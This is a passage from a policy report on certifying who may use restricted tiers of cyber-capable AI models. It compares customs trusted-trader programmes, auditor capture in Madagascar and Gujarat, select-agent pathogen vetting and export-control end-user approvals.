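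Full mutual recognition would be riskier than it seems. Suppose that two developers each admit 90% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones, that their errors are independent, and that everyone applies to both.

| Arrangement | Honest applicants admitted by each developer | Malicious applicants admitted by each, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 90% | 4 |
| Either approval counts for both | 99% | 7.2 |
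| Both approvals needed | 81% | 0.8 |

Recognition would raise the number of honest members by 10% and the number of malicious members by 80%. That may be a good trade for a tier where a malicious member can do little extra harm, but it is a bad one for a tier that unlocks working exploits. Requiring approval from both companies would shut out nearly a fifth of honest applicants and let one company veto its rival's customers.

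The developers could instead share the results of their checks while each makes its own decision about access. With an applicant's consent, OpenAI could confirm to Anthropic that it verified the firm's registration on a certain date and tested its login system. Anthropic would then skip those checks but still judge whether the firm's work needs the tier. The applicant would avoid most of the repeat paperwork, and a lenient decision at one company wouldn't bind the other.

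Removals for deliberate misuse are also worth sharing, since somebody expelled from one developer's tier will probably apply to another's. Because a mistaken removal would then hurt an innocent researcher's access everywhere, the notice should include the reasons and the result of any appeal, and the receiving developer should conduct its own review instead of imposing an automatic ban. At first, speed matters more than detail, because a member under investigation could do a great deal of damage in the week it takes to write a full report.

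### Rules for users, liability and transfer

In any tier that unlocks working exploits, named users should lose access on the day they leave or change jobs. Contractors should get access either through their own employer's approval or by being named on the client's list with an end date. The developer should hold its own vendors to the same rules and logging, because the Mythos group reportedly got in through one of those vendors.

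Liability should depend on what the member did wrong. OpenAI makes customers pay, without limit, for third parties' losses from any use of their credentials that breaks its terms. Governments that can't legally agree to this are exempt. On its face, the rule covers use by a thief, so a member that discovers its account was stolen has a strong financial reason to keep quiet, although the same contract requires it to report the theft at once. It would be better to cap liability for a member that followed the security rules and reported the theft within a day, and leave it unlimited for one that sold or lent its access.

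Even unlimited liability has little effect on a member with few assets. If a malicious user causes $9 million of damage and the consultancy that let him in has $300,000, the victims can recover about 3% of their losses. The developer could require firms that serve clients to carry insurance, as long as the required coverage isn't so high that only large vendors can afford it.

A company's approval should not transfer to a new owner, because someone who could not pass the vetting might buy a firm that has already passed it. The company should lose access when it changes owners and regain it only after passing a new check.

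The developer should also restrict what members pass on. A working exploit should go only to the owner of the affected system and to whoever has to repair the software. Other clients can have the patch or a rule that detects the attack. For example, if a consultancy finds a flaw in a payroll program while testing a bank, the bank and the program's maker get the exploit, while the consultancy's 30 other clients that run the program get a warning, and the patch when it is ready.

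## Who certifies, who pays, and how certifiers are captured

A certifier can undermine its own scheme if it is captured, meaning that its decisions serve the interests of the firms it certifies or of whoever pays it. A firm may bribe the official who reviews it, an agency may favour its largest members or admit too many firms because growth looks like success, and an auditor may report what a paying client wants. There is little direct evidence of capture in trusted-trader schemes. The best evidence comes from ordinary customs inspections in Madagascar and pollution audits in India.

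### Choosing an inspector in Madagascar

Customs provides almost half of Madagascar's tax revenue, most of it through the port of Toamasina, which has about 16 inspectors. Software is supposed to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random, allowing for workload, so that nobody can arrange to get a friendly one. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) used records from 2015 to 2018 to test whether assignments were made this way.

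The researchers counted how often each inspector handled each customs broker's declarations. A typical broker filed 173 in half a year. If 16 inspectors shared these equally, each would get about 11, and chance alone would rarely give anyone more than 20. If one inspector got 40, the assignments were probably not random. Using comparisons like this, the researchers found that about 10% of all declarations had been assigned in breach of the rule that inspectors be chosen at random.

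Those declarations carried higher taxes and listed lower prices than others for the same goods, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. The researchers never observed a bribe, but they think brokers paid the IT department or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted. Without the scheme, the port would have collected about 3% more tax. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss.

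Good pay had not prevented the corruption. Inspectors earned about 21 times the country's income per head, plus a share of the fines they issued, but only 6% of those surveyed said unethical conduct was punished. The corrupt inspectors also looked like good performers, because they had arranged to receive the most valuable cargo and so collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues.

After seeing early results, the head of customs suspended the chief of the IT department, punished some inspectors, and in November 2017 gave the job of assigning declarations to an outside company, GasyNet. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they came back about four months later. Someone in the IT department had found a way to switch off GasyNet's notification of a new declaration, which let customs staff assign it as before. About 7% of declarations bypassed GasyNet during the reform.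 The researchers discovered this by comparing the declarations GasyNet had assigned with those that cleared customs. Better IT systems eventually stopped the manipulation.

An AI developer could borrow both the random assignment and the comparison of lists. Software would assign each application to a reviewer at random, so that a sales manager couldn't steer a customer to a lenient one. Each day, someone outside the review team would compare the list of accounts that can use the restricted model with the list of approvals by the assigned reviewers. An account on only the first list would have gotten access some other way. Random assignment alone wouldn't reveal that account, just as GasyNet couldn't see the declarations it never received.

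### Bribery over certified status

Other customs bribery cases involve inspections. In Indonesia, prosecutors allege that officials changed the rules that select goods for physical inspection so that one company's counterfeit goods escaped it. VOI's *KPK Reveals There is a Quota of Rp7 Billion Per Month* reports that the company made payments between December 2025 and February 2026. Indonesia's anti-corruption agency had already described this method in a study of import corruption, according to VOI, but the weakness remained. By June, the agency was also investigating a former regional customs official who now sits on the state's Supreme Audit Agency, according to Metro TV's *KPK Investigating Suspects of Customs and Excise Corruption Case* (2026). In the United States, a court sentenced a former CBP officer to 23 years in prison for taking bribes to let vehicles carrying drugs and unauthorised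 migrants through his lane, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Receiving Bribes*.

None of these officials sold certified status. Documented cases of such sales are hard to find, and it is unclear whether they are rare or nobody has looked. Toamasina's scheme went undetected until researchers got access to four years of records, and few customs agencies have shared that much. Sales of certified status may be less common than bribes to clear a single shipment, because a bribed officer can let a smuggler's truck through that night, while certification takes months, leaves a file, and usually involves more than one official. But a certificate can last for years and lowers the chance of inspection for every shipment, so it should be worth a much larger bribe.

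The Indonesian case is probably the closest to what could go wrong in tiered access to AI. The alleged bribes paid for a change in the software's rules, after which honest officers could follow the rules and still let the goods through. An employee who can edit the list of approved accounts, or lower a classifier's sensitivity for one customer, has the same power.

### Large members and growing programmes

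It is plausible that certifiers favour large members, but almost nobody has measured this. Trusted-trader schemes contain many large firms, but fixed costs and efficient use of staff explain much of that. CBP suspended two of the biggest American railways in 2023. Showing bias would require comparing how the agency treated large and small members after similar incidents, and its enforcement records were too incomplete for that.

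Credit-rating agencies provide better evidence, because bond issuers usually pay for the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake (summarised in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

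Agencies' interest in expanding their programmes is easier to see, since they advertise it. iChongqing's *Chongqing Leads in Western China with 100 AEO-Certified Companies* (2023) presents the number of certified firms as a regional achievement. The Korea Customs Service publicised nearly 300 billion won in gains for its programme's members in a single year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AEO-Certified Companies Reaped Nearly 300 Billion Won in Economic Benefits Last Year*. In its plan for improving the programme, *上海海关关于发布 AEO 行动方案的通告* (2023), Shanghai Customs measures success by firms' own experience.

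Every quarter, U.S. Customs and Border Protection reports three main figures for CTPAT: how many members comply with the security criteria, how much importers save through fewer examinations ($46 million in fiscal 2023), and what share of imports by value its trade partnership programmes cover. Admitting more firms tends to raise the last two. None of these figures measures seizures from members or refusals of bad applicants, so a manager could improve all three while the programme became less safe.

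CBP also counts surveys of members as independent oversight. In 2010, 98% of respondents said they trusted their CTPAT specialist, and in 2020, 83% had not considered leaving the program. These results are useful for judging service, but a member that was breaking the rules undetected would presumably also be satisfied. The 2020 survey came from the University of Houston, and CT Strategies, the consultancy that employs former CTPAT directors, oversaw the project.

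Some certifiers also coach the firms they judge. China's current rules commit customs to helping firms strengthen their compliance (General Administration of Customs of China, *中华人民共和国海关注册登记和备案企业信用管理办法*, 2026). In South Korea, an industry group called the Korea AEO Association reviews applicants' documents for customs and tells applicants how to fix gaps (*Support for Documentary Review*). It also examines firms in advance to help them pass (*Support for preliminary audit*). Coaching can make a weak firm safer, and small firms may need it, but a reviewer who has spent months preparing an applicant has a stake in seeing it pass.

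This evidence shows only a motive for lax admission. The clearest sign that CTPAT put growth first is still its early practice of granting benefits in exchange for a signature. By the end of 2007, CBP had suspended or removed 146 of the 6,290 members it had validated, about 2.3%, according to GAO. The rate might be low because nearly all of them were sound, or because CBP was reluctant to lose them.

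### A pilot with one validation

An agency that lacks the staff or access to check firms itself can let private companies do it. CBP tried this in China in 2007. Its own staff could not validate suppliers there, so members that imported only from China could not get the larger benefits that follow a validation. In the SAFE Port Act, Congress had also ordered a one-year voluntary test of outside validators.

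In the pilot GAO describes, CBP identified 304 importers that bought at least 75% of their imports from China, and 11 contractors qualified to check them. Contractors had to carry liability insurance, sign confidentiality agreements, document how they trained their staff, and have no direct or indirect control over the firm they were checking. They had 15 working days after a validation to send CBP their findings. CBP kept the power to decide what the findings meant and which tier the member deserved, and the member paid the whole cost.

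By mid-December 2007, 14 of the 304 importers had expressed interest and one had gone through a validation, but CBP had not yet received the results. An official at the Department of Homeland Security said that members worried mainly about the cost and about sharing business secrets with another company. Both worries are understandable, since importers don't pay a contractor when CBP makes the visit itself, and a contractor that inspects a toy importer's factories might soon work for a rival. The importers also already had the basic benefits of certification, so some may have seen little reason to pay for more.

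CBP was not prepared to handle the contractors' results. It didn't give them the questionnaire its own specialists used, so each of the 11 companies would have developed its own, and CBP staff would have had to copy the answers into the official form. CBP also had no standard procedure for reviewing the results and, because interest was low, did not plan to write one.

The pilot produced only one validation, too few to judge whether outside validators are accurate. It does suggest that firms won't volunteer to pay for a check that exposes their secrets when they can manage without it. An AI developer that wants outside validators would have to make the check a condition of the tier, or pay for it. The conflict-of-interest rule also left a gap, because it barred a contractor from controlling the firm but still let the firm pay the contractor.

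### Gujarat's pollution auditors

That gap was the subject of an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the court required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, and it barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

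The safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a shorter account by Duflo and her colleagues, puts the cost of a thorough audit at 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, or about $430 to $850 at the time. Factories and auditors both said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Several of the most respected auditors had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

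With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers split 473 factories at random into two groups for 2009 and 2010. One group kept the old system. The other 233 factories got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, so the factory could neither reward nor punish it.
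- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy as measured by these re-checks. The most accurate third earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

The researchers also ran unannounced re-checks under the old system to compare auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

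| | Factory chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the limit, which was more believable than a very low reading and attracted no attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The same auditors often worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so their character and training can't explain the difference.

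About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the old one, a cut that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. More inspections alone did much less. In a parallel test, the researchers raised government inspections from roughly two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution fell too little to distinguish from chance.

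The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks, or the re-checks without the higher fee. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but it does not come from a randomized comparison. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The regulator sometimes punished polluters, which clearly matters because it gave factories a reason to care what an honest report contained.

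Gujarat made random assignment and accuracy checks permanent in January 2015, according to 3ie, the research funder that supported the experiment. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted the fixed fee. India's 2025 national audit rules assign auditors at random and bar them from having financial or family ties to the projects they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later guidelines.

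### When the developer sells the access it certifies

CBP earns nothing when it certifies an importer, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models. They also write the rules for the restricted tiers, admit most of the members, monitor them, and decide whether to remove them. They have good reasons to do this carefully, since they would lose customers and perhaps face lawsuits if a disaster were traced to a member, but they would bear only part of the damage.

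On the earlier figures, where one user in 2,250 is malicious and does $9 million of extra damage a year, giving access to a bank with 50 users adds about $200,000 a year in expected damage. If a reviewer learns that the bank doesn't screen its contractors, and judges its users ten times as risky, the expected damage rises to $2 million. If the access is worth $1.5 million a year to the bank and the developer together, the developer should refuse. But if the account brings the developer $1 million a year in profit and it expects to bear a tenth of the damage, it gains $800,000 by granting access.

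The same incentives work against small applicants. A volunteer who maintains widely used software might pay the developer $2,400 a year. If certifying her costs about as much as CBP spends per member, roughly $3,700, the developer loses money even if nothing goes wrong. Yet her access might be worth $50,000 a year to other people and carry $8,000 in expected damage, so society would gain from admitting her.

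Developers could also use admission against competitors. Both companies have their own code-scanning products. A start-up with a rival scanner may need access to the strongest models to compete, and must apply to one of these companies to get it. Even without refusing, the developer might hold the start-up back by delaying its application for three months or asking a long list of questions about how its product works.

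No good public evidence shows that either company has done any of this. Both have spent money on small defenders and open-source maintainers, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the example, and OpenAI gives security vendors their own partner programme. Anthropic's early choice of the largest software makers could reflect favouritism or the sensible aim of protecting as many users as possible. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing who applied and why the company turned some of them down.

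A developer can reduce the conflict of interest without giving up control. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one credit-rating agency, a team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business. An AI developer could keep its reviewers away from the sales team, hide from them how much the applicant spends, and never link their bonuses to approvals. These steps cost little, but they don't help much if a senior executive can overrule the reviewers, so each override should require a written reason that an outsider can later read.

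### Four possible certifiers

Most published proposals let the developer decide who gets access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out a process that developers can use to choose how widely to share cyber capabilities while giving defenders priority. The best argument for this approach is that the developer knows what its new model can do weeks before anyone else, sees the logs, and can cut off an account within minutes. Any outside certifier would depend on the developer for all three.

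A government doesn't lose a sale when it refuses an applicant. It can check criminal records and intelligence that a company can't lawfully see, and in many countries an applicant it refuses can go to court. These advantages matter most for a small tier where one bad member could do enormous damage, and Anthropic already involves the US government in its Specialized tier. But governments can be slow, and CTPAT's 180 days for an appeal would span several model releases. A government may also want the same capabilities for its own spies, or favour firms at home. And as Toamasina shows, officials may still profit from approving applicants unlawfully.

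Professional bodies know their trade, so a panel of experienced penetration testers could tell from an applicant's past reports whether she does the work she describes, when a general reviewer might not. Such a body can also expel a member and damage her whole career, which is a much stronger threat than losing one account. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST as supporting evidence. But established firms may run the body and keep newcomers out, or the body may hesitate to expel a member who pays a large fee. Gujarat's auditors also had professional qualifications, and these did not keep their reports honest.

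An independent credentialing body would check each researcher's identity and record once, on behalf of every developer, and would not gain or lose a sale by its decision. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar arrangement in which the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI products. The bill concerned models, not their users, but the same structure could serve both. However, one mistaken approval would open every developer's tier at once. If developers could choose among several such bodies, the bodies might compete by being lenient, much as Gujarat's auditors competed on price.

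The tasks can be split between different bodies. Identity, employment and past record change slowly and don't depend on the model, so an independent body could check them for everyone. Whether an applicant should have access to a particular model depends on what that model can do, so the developer is better placed to decide, with government help for the most dangerous tier. The developer should also monitor use, because it has the logs. But applicants should be able to appeal its refusals to somebody who doesn't work for it, especially when they are rival security companies.

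Following Gujarat's example, developers should pay into a common pool, perhaps in proportion to their number of members, and the pool would pay the credentialing body and the appeal panel regardless of what they decided. No developer could then threaten to take its business elsewhere. This would be hard to arrange voluntarily, because a developer that stayed out would save money and could offer faster approval.

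### Outside evaluators in late 2026

The largest developers have recently given outsiders internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

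OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also agreed to voluntary commitments under September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

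None of these arrangements appears to cover decisions about who gets access. METR's staff at Anthropic could perhaps use their broad access to the company to review such decisions, but the announced terms don't assign them that task. OpenAI's assessors could review them only if their agreed scope included it. The accord's auditors might do so if the standards due in January treat admission to a tier as an internal control. That would be a sensible reading, because a company that protects its model from theft can still lose control of it by giving the wrong customers access.

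These arrangements also differ in how far they remove the conflict that Gujarat's reform addressed. Anthropic's lack of a veto is valuable, since factories under Gujarat's old system could in effect veto a report by choosing another auditor. But each developer chose its evaluators, and under the accord each company hires its own auditor. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It would be more practical for a second organisation to repeat a sample of the first one's work, without either company choosing the sample.

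*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, argues that outside auditors should get deep access to private information and check developers' claims about safety and security. A claim such as "we vet our members carefully" would suit this kind of audit, but an auditor needs something to measure it against. That is harder to find here than in Gujarat, where engineers could put an instrument in the chimney, because no instrument measures an applicant's intent.

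An auditor can still repeat the parts of a review that have a right answer, such as whether the organisation exists, whether its login resists phishing, and whether the owner of a system gave permission. If reviewers go wrong in 5% of cases, a random sample of only 60 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Detecting favouritism takes far more files. If reviewers wrongly approve 10% of large customers but only 5% of small ones, an auditor would need about 430 files of each kind to detect the difference, which is roughly a year's work for four people who each check one file a day.

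The auditor could also create cases where it already knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. For an access tier, the auditor would submit fake applications, such as ones from a consultancy with no real clients, a researcher with borrowed credentials, or a hospital with a forged consent letter. If the developer approved 8 out of 40, the auditor could estimate that it admits about 20% of such applicants, with a plausible range of 9% to 36%. A determined criminal might submit a more convincing application than the auditor's, so the true rate could be higher.

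Some of the invented applicants should look like large customers and others like small ones, and both groups should have the same faults. If the developer approved more of the large ones, the auditor would have direct evidence of favouritism. A few others should pose as honest competitors, to test whether they wait longer. The developer would have to agree to the test in advance without knowing the names or dates. A senior employee outside the review team would block each approved account before it could reach the restricted model.

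## Vetting for dangerous pathogens and controlled technology

CTPAT speeds up border clearance for member firms, but any importer may bring in the same goods. Two other US schemes resemble an AI access tier more closely because they control who may have something dangerous at all. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may work with the pathogens and toxins on a federal list of "select agents", such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. The Validated End-User (VEU) programme lets approved foreign companies receive sensitive American technology without a separate licence for each shipment.

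### From a forged letterhead to federal registration

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that the supplier told Harris only an established laboratory could open an account, so he faxed false details on a forged letterhead, giving his home address. The supplier shipped the vials four days after he ordered them. Harris had meanwhile phoned to complain about the delay, and his comments about his planned experiments made the staff suspicious. Police found the vials, still sealed, in the glove compartment of his car. No law at the time prohibited him from having them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

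Congress responded in 1996, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register before they sent or received a listed pathogen. A laboratory that already had anthrax and did not send it elsewhere did not have to register. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, causing 22 cases and five deaths. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the strain, but the list was probably incomplete because of that gap in registration.

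Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the registration requirement to possession and barred certain people from access, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime. They also made it a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research.

### Laboratories, people and vials

A laboratory that wants to register must list the agents it will hold, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors then visit, and the laboratory can't acquire any of the agents until it has passed, whereas CTPAT grants its first benefits before any visit. The laboratory's certificate covers only the work described in it. In 2024 the registration program approved 960 amendments to registrations, 126 of which added a new research aim.

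The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports 230 registered organisations for 2024, 36% of them universities. The FBI runs a records check on everyone who applies for access, and approval lasts three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That is about as many as the imaginary AI tier in earlier examples had, so a government can evidently check individuals on that scale.

During the year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people. Seven of them were in the United States unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. Four of the 18 appealed, and all lost. The listed reasons did not include suspected terrorism. The check may still deter people who know they would fail it.

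The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, about one for every 1.2 organisations, whereas a CTPAT member may wait four years between visits. Some of these inspections assessed new applicants or new rooms, so inspectors would visit an established laboratory less often than the average suggests. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. In 2025 the program sent out 88% of its 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days.

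Inspectors grade each breach as low, moderate or serious. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* gives laboratories examples of each grade and explains how the grades relate to enforcement. CBP wrote a comparable table for CTPAT only in 2026. According to the program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*, inspectors found 3,447 breaches from 2019 to 2023. About 44% concerned biosafety and 13% security. The average number per inspection fell from 4.2 to 3.1, which could mean laboratories became safer or inspections became less demanding.

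Laboratories must report every theft, loss and release immediately. A release can be as small as a needle-stick injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet.

| Reports in 2024 | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 | |
| Losses | 9 | 8 record-keeping problems; 1 later recovered |
| Releases, registered organisations | 83 | 69 people monitored or treated, no illness |
| Releases, unregistered organisations | 190 | 876 people monitored or treated, no illness |

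Most of the people exposed worked outside the program, in places such as hospital laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample before they know what it contains. The program also reports that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work with select agents since the program began in 2003.

The absence of thefts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a thief can take a speck of bacteria from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials. An inventory is better at detecting a missing vial or a missing quantity of toxin, which doesn't reproduce. When something does appear to be missing, the cause is usually a clerical error. Morse cites a review of 88 loss reports from 2004 to 2010, only one of which proved to be a real loss. The FBI concluded that this sample, lost during shipping, had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility.

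The program did not suspend or expel anyone in 2024. It referred one organisation for a possible fine over its inventory records and notified the FBI of 14 security matters, including a trespasser and a suspected phishing email.

Admission can be very slow. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019. The annual report doesn't explain the delays, and an applicant may take years to build a suitable laboratory. But if an AI developer took five years to admit a hospital, the model the hospital had applied to use would be obsolete.

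### The anthrax letters and the authorised insider

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010 and said he had acted alone. Its evidence included rare mutations that the spores in the letters shared with a flask of spores in his care, and the long hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings.

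In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed only the scientific part of the FBI's case. It found the genetic evidence consistent with an origin in that flask but less conclusive than the Department of Justice had claimed, and said that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Morse writes only that the spores "presumably" came from a federal laboratory. The review article *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* describes the attack as a suspected insider crime.

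If the FBI was right, the attacker already had permission to handle anthrax, and a criminal record check would not have excluded him. The government changed its rules on that assumption. A 2010 executive order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) told agencies to identify the biological agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, now called Tier 1. The order also warned that costly, complicated rules could discourage legitimate research. A federal panel chose 13 agents, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. By 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organisations had approval for at least one Tier 1 agent.

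Morse lists the extra requirements for Tier 1. A laboratory must judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and brief its staff every year on recognising and reporting suspicious behaviour. Only people with specific approval may enter outside normal hours. The laboratory also needs three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and a way of screening visitors.

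Continuing assessment can catch problems that the FBI's check misses, because a colleague may notice that somebody has become angry or erratic long before a three-year approval runs out. But scientists under assessment may avoid seeking treatment for depression because they fear losing access. In a survey that Morse cites, many researchers worried that even an accidental breach of the rules could damage their careers.

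Morse's list doesn't include a two-person rule, which would require a second authorised person to be present whenever somebody handles the agent. The closest measure on the list is the limit on out-of-hours access. A two-person rule would have made it harder to work alone at night, but it also takes up a second trained scientist's time in every session, and a colleague at the next bench may not notice a few drops going missing.

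### Papers per million dollars

Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure what the rules of 2001 and 2002 had cost science. They counted published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, left out papers that the rules would not affect, such as reviews, and compared the counts with federal research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and isn't on the list. They also interviewed researchers by phone. Morse gives the main results:

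| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

If the control shows how much costs rose for everybody, the fall left to explain is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. *Study*, a news article by Moseman in Discover, reports no change for the control. If so, a general rise in costs would explain none of the fall.

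The rules are one explanation, and the researchers' own accounts support it. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that all the scientists she had spoken to complained of paperwork, and that research money was going to cameras, guards and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that she got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory used for training.

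But much else changed between the two periods the study compares. Morse notes that it did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories, or the fact that universities increasingly charged salaries to grants. Funding also grew very quickly after the attacks. The first million dollars probably goes to experiments that are ready to run, while later millions may pay for new buildings, where it takes years to produce a paper. Morse has some reason to defend the rules, because he helped design the first version and worked for an agency that enforces them, but his objections are sound. The study shows that research became more expensive, but not how much of the increase came from the rules.

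The field also grew, with markedly more papers per year, more institutions and new scientists, although many did not stay. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated, and they rated the FBI's check as the most effective part of the system. The survey would have missed anyone who had already given up the work. At the end of 2012, the program had over 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people. By the end of 2024, it had lost more than 40% of the facilities and 32% of the people. Some had probably finished their projects, and others may have decided that the work wasn't worth the trouble.

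Burdens like these can make an AI tier not worth having. In the break-even calculation, each honest member had to provide about $4,000 of benefit to offset the risk from malicious ones. A tier whose honest members would each do $6,000 of good with their access is worthwhile, but if paperwork halves their output, the benefit falls to $3,000 each and the tier does more harm than good.

### Validated end-users in China

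American companies need a licence to export certain technology, such as advanced chipmaking machines. In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that grants these licences, began approving factories in China to receive specified goods without a licence. A committee of several departments considered whether a factory did only civilian work, had followed export rules in the past, could keep the necessary records and would let American officials visit. The committee had to approve a factory unanimously, but a majority could remove one or take goods off its approved list.

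In January 2008, within months of the first five approvals, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, said that two of the approved firms had close links to China's military industry. The US put a third, the chipmaker SMIC, on a trade blacklist in December 2020 because of its alleged military ties. The blacklisting suggests that an approval can become outdated even if the original review was careful. It doesn't prove the reviewers were wrong about SMIC in 2007, since both the company and American policy could have changed over the next 13 years.

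On-site reviews depended on the Chinese government. GAO warned in 2008 that the Commerce Department had no agreement with China on visits to the approved factories, which limited the department's ability to confirm that the factories were using equipment as promised. CBP had the same problem with CTPAT members' suppliers in China.

The programme became much more valuable after October 2022, when the United States broadly restricted China's access to chip technology. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and the status spared them slow, case-by-case reviews, according to *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025). IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools* reports that the exemption depended on continuing security commitments at the factories.

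In autumn 2024 the bureau opened the programme to data centres abroad that wanted advanced American AI chips. Applicants had to describe their security and customers, and agree to visits. Data centres rent their chips to others, so the government was again relying on approved firms to know clients it had never vetted itself, as CBP does with customs brokers.

### What happened when the status ended

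On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would withdraw the Korean chipmakers' validated end-user status. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three Chinese subsidiaries, effective 120 days after publication, at the end of December. One was a factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had finished buying from Intel earlier that year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also lost its status.

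The Bureau of Industry and Security called the programme a "loophole" and argued that no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. Status was therefore lost because policy changed, and a company could have met every condition and still lost it. The bureau said it intended to license the firms to keep operating their existing factories.

TrendForce reports an American estimate that the change could require up to 1,000 extra export approvals a year. The government then offered annual approvals, and on 30 December two people familiar with the matter said Samsung and SK Hynix had received theirs for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Annual approvals avoided a sudden stop but made planning harder. A factory with open-ended status can order a part when a machine breaks, but one with an annual licence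 has to predict which parts and machines it will need.

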